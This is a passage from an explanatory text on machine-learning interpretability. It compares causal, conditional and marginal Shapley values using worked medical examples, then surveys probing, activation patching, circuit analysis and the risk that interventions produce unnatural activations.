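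The causal method needs a graph. The marker gets 0 because stamping a code on a film doesn't affect the patient's lungs. Suppose the classifier also had the hospital's name as a separate input and ignored it, as it does the marker. The name gets 0.06 if patients catch pneumonia on the larger hospital's wards, because sending someone there makes a patch more likely. It gets 0 if doctors refer people there because they already have pneumonia.

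*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) derives the scores for x₁ in any linear model f = βx₂ that ignores x₁, where both features average zero and x₁ predicts x₂ with slope α. The marginal score is 0 and the conditional score is ½αβx₁, whatever the causal relationship between the features. The causal score is ½αβx₁ if x₁ causes x₂ or if each affects the other, and 0 if x₂ causes x₁ or if a hidden factor causes both.

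Crediting a feature that the model ignores can be reasonable if the question is about the world. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores attribute both predictions to the temperature in almost the same way. Causal scores also credit the season, which affects the temperature, so they reflect that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

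### Breakfast and diabetes

In both of these examples, a feature gets credit for something it at least predicts. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a feature that predicts nothing by itself gets a large score. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

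where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise. Martin and Haufe assume that 15% of patients have diabetes, that intake is normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and that the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Intake and diabetes are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4(G − 0.4C) − 43.73), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

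The probabilities and scores that follow are calculated from these equations. At a glucose reading of 150, the probability of diabetes is about 99.9% if the patient's intake was 60 but about 21% if it was 110, because a large breakfast can account for the high reading without diabetes. If the doctor knows the reading but not the breakfast, the probability is about 92%. If the doctor knows only the breakfast, the probability is 15% whatever the patient ate.

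For the patient who ate 110, the ordinary (conditional) Shapley value of intake is

φ(C) = ½[P(Y | C) − P(Y)] + ½[P(Y | G, C) − P(Y | G)] = ½(0.150 − 0.150) + ½(0.208 − 0.922) ≈ −0.36

For a patient with the same reading who ate 60, it is about +0.04. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

The negative score comes from collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, so among patients with a reading of 150, those who ate a lot are less likely to have the disease. Intake is a *suppressor variable*, a feature that improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

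Martin and Haufe's alternative, the *causal-context* or cc-Shapley value, keeps the weights in the Shapley formula but replaces the difference in brackets with

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The investigator observes the feature under study, Xⱼ, and sets the others by intervention. Setting glucose to 150 is like typing 150 into the patient's record without taking a blood sample. The number then carries no information about the patient, so knowing about the breakfast doesn't change the probability of diabetes, which stays at 15%. Intake therefore scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0.

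Glucose keeps its ordinary score of 0.42 because nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so setting breakfast intake has the same consequences as observing it. Knowledge of breakfast still affects the importance of glucose, but nothing else. The method loses completeness, because the two scores no longer sum to the difference between the patient's probability of diabetes and the average. They add up to 0.42, while that difference is only 0.06.

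The bias can also reverse the sign of a real risk factor's score. In a second artificial example, body mass index (BMI) raises the chance of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise blood sugar readings. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, while causal-context values correctly showed it as a risk factor. Martin and Haufe also scored seven proteins measured in real cells as predictors of an eighth. One of the seven, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein by itself. The causal-context scores preserved this association, but the ordinary scores for PKC were mixed or negative. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so this example illustrates the method more than it tests it.

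### Explaining the model or explaining the disease

Intake's negative score accurately describes how a good model behaves, but it is misleading about the disease. A model that estimates diabetes well from these two features has to correct the glucose reading for breakfast. Raising the intake entry from 60 to 110 while leaving glucose at 150 lowers the model's output from 99.9% to 21%. Intake is therefore a driver of the output, and methods that explain the model should report this. Both methods do, giving intake a marginal score of about −0.41 and a causal score of about −0.36 for the patient who ate 110.

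Martin and Haufe object that people use these scores to check whether a model is sound and to make scientific discoveries, and both uses require knowing whether a feature has a negative score because it lowers the risk or because it corrects another feature. The scores look alike in both cases, and only outside knowledge of the causes can distinguish them. Haufe and others had already shown that even the weights of a linear model highlight suppressors.

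One earlier method avoids collider bias by scoring each feature alone, without conditioning on the others. But it misses features that matter only in combination. If the outcome occurs when exactly one of two independent switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, neither switch alone predicts the outcome. Martin and Haufe designed the causal-context value to capture such combinations without reintroducing collider bias.

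Janzing and colleagues argue for explaining the model as it is. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The only causal fact their method requires is that the entries cause the output. Changing one entry doesn't change the others, so they draw the absent entries from their usual joint distribution, which gives marginal values. In their example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two features are always both 0 or both 1. Marginal values give x₂ no credit, while conditional values give it half.

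They also compared the methods on linear models and found that marginal values had smaller errors. This adds little to the argument because they defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

A more serious objection to marginal values is that computing them involves running the model on combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, such as a huge breakfast with a very low glucose reading. The training data barely constrain the model's output for such combinations, so a score can reflect behaviour that real patients would almost never trigger.

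Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant set up to ten features to their average values, in order of the features' scores. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, which sometimes directed applicants to features the model barely used.

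For their opposite case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. But marginal scores did about as well when the team fitted an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional scores took six hours.

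Conditional scores may also help find proxies. Chen and colleagues used four features, but not BMI, to predict deaths. BMI still received some importance in the conditional scores because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. An auditor could use these scores to see whether a model relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers excluded, though a simple check of correlations would also work.

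Conditional scores are "true to the data" in this sense, but they can mislead about causes. They do so in the diabetes test because the outcome causes the glucose reading, whereas in the gene simulation the features caused the outcome. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, from 2026, still describes the choice between the two kinds of score as controversial. For someone who wants to know what drives a particular model, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, as long as nobody reads the result as a statement about the disease.

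A feature score that is correct for one model may be wrong for another. Suppose two features are nearly interchangeable, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when such alternative models exist, no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

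### Four ways to use causal knowledge

Several other versions of Shapley values use causal knowledge, besides the causal and causal-context ones. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps the conditional method but weights feature orderings unequally, usually by allowing only those that put causes before their effects. *do-Shapley values* replace the model's output with the real outcome, so v(S) = E[Y | do(S)].

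The last column of the table gives the score for intake, calculated for the patient with a reading of 150 and an intake of 110.

| Variant | Prior needed | Question answered | Cost | Intake's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | A causal order of the features, which may be partial | What does each feature add once its known causes are known? | Sampling from conditional distributions | 0 |
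| Causal | The same, plus which groups of features share a hidden common cause | What is each feature's total effect on the model's output? | Sampling from conditional distributions | −0.36 |
| do-Shapley | A causal graph that includes the outcome | How would setting each feature change the real outcome? | Up to 2ⁿ interventions to estimate | 0 |
| Causal-context | A causal graph that includes the outcome, with no hidden confounders | What does each feature reveal about the outcome, free of collider bias? | Two fitted models for every feature and context | 0 |

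The three zeros have different explanations, which the scores for glucose make clearer. The do-Shapley value of glucose is also 0, because a high reading does not cause diabetes. That is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement the diagnosis is based on. Its asymmetric value is 0.06, because breakfast comes first in the causal order and the method considers glucose only once breakfast is known. Its causal-context value is 0.42, because that method also counts the information the reading provides when breakfast is unknown.

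Martin and Haufe point out that asymmetric values treat causes and effects of the outcome inconsistently. A feature X gets credit if it affects the outcome through another feature M, but none if the outcome affects X through M, because M then comes before X in the order and already contains all the information X provides about the outcome.

Heskes and colleagues found that adding a causal link with no strength can also make asymmetric values jump. In the two-switch example, each switch gets ¼ when the output is 1. Adding an arrow with zero effect from the first switch to the second changes the scores to 0 and ½. The other kinds of score they compared do not change. The researchers still see a case for asymmetric scoring when events follow a clear order in time, since people tend to credit the earliest cause.

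### Estimating the scores

*shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user supplies a partial causal order that sorts the features into groups, without ordering the features within a group. For causal values, the user also states whether the features in each group share a hidden common cause. If they do, setting one feature leaves the others in the group unchanged. If the features affect each other instead, setting one changes the rest.

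The calculations for do-Shapley values are harder. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use an example in which an employee's salary depends on age, education and seniority. Age is a confounder of education and salary, so the expected salary after setting education to e is

E[Y | do(E = e)] = E_A[ E[Y | E = e, A] ]

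The investigator finds the expected salary for people of each age with that education, then averages over the ages of all employees. Each set of features may require a different formula and newly fitted models, and ten features can form 1,024 sets.

Parafita and colleagues instead fit one structural causal model to the data and simulate every intervention in it. The model's equations and noise terms need not match the real ones. If an effect is identifiable, the graph and the distribution of the observed data determine it, so any model that has the right graph and reproduces that distribution gives the right answer. The method even allows hidden confounders, as long as the effects remain identifiable.

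Many interventions are also redundant. If education affected salary only through seniority, setting both would give the same expected salary as setting seniority alone. Parafita and colleagues use an algorithm that reduces the number of sets to evaluate. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) gives an exact method whose running time is proportional to the number of sets that can't be simplified, which ranges from the number of features, d, to 2ᵈ, depending on the graph. The paper also proves that only the d effects of setting a single feature need to be identifiable, so the method can be used with weaker causal knowledge.

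Causal-context values do not yet have such shortcuts. Martin and Haufe simulate the interventions and fit two prediction models for each feature and context. They acknowledge that this does not scale to many features and that the method does not suit images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning across images.

### Learned graphs and wrong graphs

Researchers who don't know the causal graph can try to learn it from data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables. The algorithm removes the link between any two that are independent when certain others are held fixed, then uses colliders to work out the direction of some of the remaining links. The IDA algorithm then estimates the strength of each link. Causal SHAP fills in absent features according to the learned graph, multiplies each feature's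 score by its share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescales the scores so that they add up.

In one artificial data set, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, but coffee has no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered this causal graph. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, compared with 1.95 from a standard version of SHAP. Causal SHAP's score for smoking was 5.35, close to the reference value of 5.22.

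However, Causal SHAP is unsuitable for finding shortcuts because it gives a score of 0 to any feature without a causal path to the outcome, even if the model relies on that feature. The standard score for coffee may correctly show that the trained model uses coffee as a stand-in for smoking, which a score of 0 would hide. Causal SHAP would also hide the shortcut in the first pneumonia classifier, S = 0.1 + 0.5L + 0.3M. Erasing the marker lowers that classifier's score by 0.30, but the marker doesn't cause pneumonia, so with a correct graph the method would give it 0 and pass its credit to other features.

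Causal SHAP's advantage on real data is too small to be convincing. Ng and colleagues added features to a model's input from the highest score to the lowest and measured how well the model separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP beat the best alternative by 0.0005 on irritable bowel syndrome data and by 0.0008 on colorectal cancer data, but results varied by about 0.02 between runs.

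The PC algorithm, as Ng and colleagues use it, also assumes no hidden variables. Suppose the X-ray archive did not record which hospital took each image. The marker and pneumonia would remain associated whichever recorded variables the algorithm held fixed, so it would keep a link between them. If it directed that link from the marker to pneumonia, the scores would wrongly treat the marker as a cause of the disease.

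A wrong graph drawn by hand can do similar damage. If an investigator wrongly assumes that breakfast and glucose both cause diabetes, fixing glucose no longer separates breakfast from the disease, and the causal-context score for an intake of 110 goes from 0 back to −0.36. The method removes the false association only if the investigator already knows that diabetes causes the glucose reading. Such mistakes don't affect marginal values, which don't use a causal graph of the world.

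### What the scores cannot guarantee

A Shapley value may reveal little about how the model responds to a change in a feature, even without a mistaken graph. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does *integrated gradients*, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one.

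A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose the input is income on a scale from 0 to 1, half the people in the reference data have an income of 0, and the other half have 1. For an applicant with an income of 0.5, completeness requires the score to be

φ = f(0.5) − ½[f(0) + f(1)]

If all three outputs are 0.5, the score is 0 whether the model is flat around 0.5, rises steeply through it or falls steeply through it. The score therefore doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant.

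Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any feature of any case, under two conditions. The reference data must include values outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do. Suppose a user relies on the score to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near a case. *Specificity* is the worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that

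specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem rules out two common inferences: that a positive score means raising the feature will raise the output, and that a score of zero means the model ignores the feature. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result.

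The theorem covers only the worst case, so the scores might still work well on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard data sets. They trained ten networks on each and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

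A causal graph doesn't solve this problem because it describes the data, not the shape of the model's response. Causal, conditional and marginal values are identical when the features are independent, so the theorem applies to all three.

The theorem leaves several options. Scores are reliable for linear models, and the gradient (the model's rate of change at the case itself) is reliable for very small changes. An investigator can also test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output can't change faster than the input. A narrower question, such as whether erasing the hospital marker changes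 one patient's pneumonia score, takes only two runs of the classifier.

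## Intervening on the model's internal parts

Erasing the hospital marker can show that the marker raises a patient's pneumonia score, but not which parts of the network are responsible. To look for those parts, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier meant to detect a concept from the network's activations. If a probe can distinguish marked images from unmarked ones using the activations at some layer, that layer contains information about the marker, but the network may not use it, as in the refusal example. Even the classifier S = 0.1 + 0.8L, which ignores the marker, might carry this information through several layers, because training doesn't necessarily remove irrelevant information.

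### What a probe can read and what the model uses

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from BERT's activations. They removed the directions in activation space that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did much better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the resulting activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

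Any large deletion can damage a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows results for words that BERT could see, which it predicted correctly 94% of the time before any deletion.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
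| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start and end of phrases fairly well, but deleting this information doesn't reduce BERT's accuracy at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it only in earlier layers. Part-of-speech information clearly matters, since deleting it reduces accuracy much more than deleting random directions does.

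The result for grammatical relations is less informative because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deleting the property (0.085). Six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence that a probe can find information the output layer doesn't need.

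Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a similar gap in *latent reasoning models*. Most language models that reason in steps write the steps in words, but a latent reasoning model feeds its own activations, known as *thoughts*, back in as input for several rounds before it answers. Other researchers had decoded intermediate results from these thoughts and concluded that the models use them as a scratchpad for arithmetic.

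Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on arithmetic problems, including two latent reasoning models called Coconut and CODI. They also trained two controls. One kept Coconut's training schedule but replaced the feedback with learned inputs that are the same for every problem. The other kept the feedback but drew 30% of its training steps from other stages of the schedule. They decoded each model's thoughts, then removed them and retested the model on 1,319 problems.

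| Model | Thoughts that decode to a correct intermediate result | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | About 25% |
| Control without feedback | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Control with mixed schedule | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The control without feedback has the most readable thoughts but loses only 5 points without them, while Coconut loses 28. When the team repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, three of the four versions lost 21 to 23 points, although their decoding rates ranged from 30% to 73%.

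They also tested the models on puzzles that require following a chain of logical relations. Coconut's thoughts seemed to show a search that gradually settled on the right path, and the control without feedback showed the same pattern. Removing Coconut's thoughts hardly changed its accuracy (98.0% with them, 97.8% without), so the apparent search doesn't explain its success.

Oddly, the mixed-schedule control did better at arithmetic without its thoughts. This may be because Coconut's schedule gradually replaces written reasoning with thoughts, so mixing the stages also trains the model to write out its steps. The control scored 39.1% without thoughts, close to the 41.9% of a model trained only on written reasoning. If this explanation is right, removing the thoughts made the model switch to another method, and the test didn't measure what the thoughts contributed when they were present.

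### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt).
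2. Choose a metric, such as how strongly the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris".
3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace the activation of one component with the saved value.
5. Compare the output with those of the two normal runs.
6. Repeat for the other components.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the two answers' *logits*, the scores that a language model gives to candidate words before it converts them to probabilities. Suppose this difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patch has restored this share of the clean behaviour:

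(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75

The choice of metric can change this figure considerably. If the metric is probability, and "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, the same three logit differences give "Rome" probabilities of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92, so the restored share is 0.93. If the metric is whether "Rome" ranks first, the share is 1. Probabilities and rankings exaggerate the importance of a component that pushes the answer over a threshold, and they can miss components that contribute just as much without doing so.

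Logit differences can also mislead. A patch that destroyed the model's knowledge of both cities would bring the difference to 0, which counts as a restored share of (0 + 2.0) / 6.0 = 0.33 even though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately.

The pair of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates components that deal with the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that deal with the language. Neither experiment will find a component that does the same thing for both prompts, even if the model can't answer without it.

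### The replacement value

Investigators can also replace an activation with a value that does not come from a matched prompt.

| Replacement | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Silences the component | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Mean over a data set | Removes what varies and keeps what is constant | The result depends on the data set |
| Value from a run with random noise added to the input | Disrupts the input without needing a second prompt | The result depends heavily on the amount of noise |
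| Value from a matched prompt | Changes only what differs between the prompts | It misses anything the prompts share |

Suppose a head outputs 10 when the right answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John", and the model's preference for "Mary" is this output minus 9. On a "Mary" sentence, the preference is normally 1. Replacing the output with its mean, 9, reduces the preference to 0, and replacing it with 8, the value from a "John" sentence, reduces the preference to −1. Setting the output to zero reduces the preference to −9, which greatly exaggerates the head's role because the rest of the network relies on an output of around 9.

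Adding noise is an unreliable way to corrupt a run. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than an influential early study used. They recommend matched prompts in most cases, partly because these tend to keep activations closer to normal.

### Restoring a part and removing a part

The procedure above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. An investigator can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run. This removes the component's normal contribution and tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour.

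Suppose two heads, A and B, both signal "Mary" in the clean run and neither does in the corrupted run. The result of patching A alone depends on how the model combines the two signals.

| Arrangement | Restore A in the corrupted run | Remove A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The answer returns to "Mary" | No change |
| Both heads are needed | No change | The model loses the answer |

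If either head is enough, removing one at a time suggests that neither matters, as with the two rocks and the bottle. Restoring one at a time suggests the same if both are needed, because each may hold only half of what the model requires. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output after restoring an activation means the relevant information was elsewhere, but that doesn't follow when both heads are needed.

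A successful restoration can also make a late component seem more important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, but only restoring the neuron brings it back. The neuron's saved activation already includes the head's effect, so restoring the neuron makes the head unnecessary.

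The direction of the intervention mattered a lot for the arithmetic model with the mixed schedule. Removing the model's thoughts raised its accuracy. But when Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one problem while restoring all its thoughts from another, this strongly restored its output for the other problem. The thoughts can therefore determine the answer, even though the model can do without them.

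### Self-repair

Networks can also compensate for damage. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that later components restored about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disabled an earlier one. If an attention head normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference, removing it might therefore lower the difference by only 0.3. An investigator would still detect the head's effect, but taking 0.3 as its normal contribution would underestimate it by a factor of more than three.

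Self-repair resembles the case where either head is enough, except that the backup is partial and may be nearly inactive until the main component fails. Self-repair helps explain why the backup head in GPT-2 contributed so much more after researchers disabled the main group. Investigators have to disable several components together to find such backups, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

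### The indirect object circuit

That backup head was found in one of the best-known studies to use activation patching, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They looked for the *circuit*, the set of connected components, that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the earlier one about the shop, which names John twice and should end with "Mary". They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the repeated one in 99.3% of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

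One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether GPT-2 does something similar, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, which changes only what one component sends to another. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three different names, so no name was the obvious answer.

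The researchers first looked for attention heads that directly affect the output. Patching three of them greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, called *name movers*, attend mainly to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

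Next they looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend. Four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and these four depend on other heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and contains only 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and word position.

Two of the groups don't fit the simple procedure. Backup name movers take over when the researchers disable the main ones, and *negative name movers* make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty for mistakes during training.

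Negative components make it harder to judge whether a circuit is complete. Suppose the helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit whose heads supply two thirds of the helpful contribution, with no negative heads, also scores 4, so it looks complete.

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria to catch such errors:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
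- *Completeness*: the circuit contains every component that the model uses for the task.
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains no irrelevant components.

One study tested a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with their means. The circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

The circuit also leaves out a large part of the computation. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and did not patch the *MLPs*, the layers that process each word position separately. Disabling any one MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made GPT-2 unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how information about the names moves between positions, and it works only with the rest of the network in place.

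The result also depends on what replaces the original activations. The researchers used mean activations from the sentences with three different names because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which helps the model. Setting activations to zero gave noisy results. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in new names but keeping the repetition shows where the model represents the names, while finding the heads that detect the repetition requires removing it.

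Later work supports this caution. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated the effect of one main head, the result depended heavily on whether they restored its activation or removed it. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Miller and others for an example of a circuit that seems to explain a behaviour on the test prompts but is brittle on a different kind of input. A published circuit is best read together with its prompts, metric and replacement values, because changing any of them could produce a different circuit.

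### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase and others found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that where patching located a fact did not predict where editing it worked best. For example, even if restoring the activations of one layer brings back the answer "Rome", another layer may be a better place to edit the model's stored fact about the Colosseum.

One likely explanation is that a model can retrieve a fact in one layer and pass it through several others. Suppose someone asks a model which city the Colosseum is in, and layer 5 retrieves "Rome" and layers 6 to 10 carry it to the output. An engineer could change the weights of layer 9 so that it outputs "Paris" instead, even though layer 5 still retrieves "Rome". A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the fact.

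A patch affects one run, but an edit changes the weights for every later input, so it should also work for other wordings of the question and leave unrelated facts alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists editing guided by localisation among the safety applications of this research. An engineer who wants to edit a fact should probably try several layers and measure the results, and use patching as one source of suggestions for where to edit.

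### Activations that no real input produces

Patching is supposed to reveal how a network normally works, but a patch can create activations that no real input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the activations for one class fill a circle of radius r around (0, 0). One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge of the circle. If an investigator copies only the first number from the first input into the second, the result is (r, r), which lies outside the circle because its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r.

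Grant and colleagues prove that if the natural region is convex (without dents or holes), some swap will produce activations outside it, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each number can take any value in its range regardless of the others, which is unlikely for the activations of a trained network.

They then measured three common methods on large language models:

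- *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. The researchers compared its rewritten activations with the originals.
- *Boundless DAS* learns which directions in the activations stand for a variable in a proposed algorithm, then patches only those directions.

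With all three methods, the altered activations would have to move farther, on average, to match natural activations than one set of natural activations would have to move to match another.

The methods can still be valid, because some divergence is harmless. If the next layer computes 2h₁ + h₂ and nothing else uses h₃, an unnatural value of h₃ can't affect the output. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A patch may leave the final output unchanged but alter an intermediate step, which matters if the claim is about that step.

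Harmful divergence can make a patch appear to succeed for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, h₁ to h₄, that feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the three units sum to more than 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The patch adds this difference to the class B activations to turn them into class A.

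| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first works only through u₃, which is never active for a natural input. Its effect is therefore not evidence that the network uses the patched direction to recognise class A.

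The same patch can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. Without the patch, the network never chooses C when this number is below 1, but with the patch it chooses C whenever the number is above 0.75. An investigator who tested only lower values would miss the problem.

One possible safeguard is to move each patched activation to the nearest point between natural activations of the intended class. In the example, both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural class A activations. This turns u₃ off, but all three units are then 0 and the network chooses B. So a point midway between two natural activations may not behave like either of them.

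Strong interventions make divergence more likely. Aswal and colleagues multiplied the most influential part of each thought by up to 100 to see whether this could change the answer to a logic puzzle. For one of the Llama models, almost nothing happened until the factor reached 100, when many answers suddenly changed. They acknowledge that unnatural activations may have caused this, in which case it would be poor evidence that the thoughts have a small influence in normal use.

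Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which directions to patch. Suppose a patch should produce an activation in which one variable has value u and another has value w. They average natural activations that have both values and call the result h_CL. During training, they add a penalty for the distance between the patched activation ĥ and this average:

L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

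The first term measures the distance between the two activations, and the second lowers the penalty when they point in the same direction. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate.

They also trained a small network on artificial data with ten classes. Replacing the usual training objective with a version of the penalty reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence was associated with better transfer, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer. However, these runs used three different training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of this relationship.

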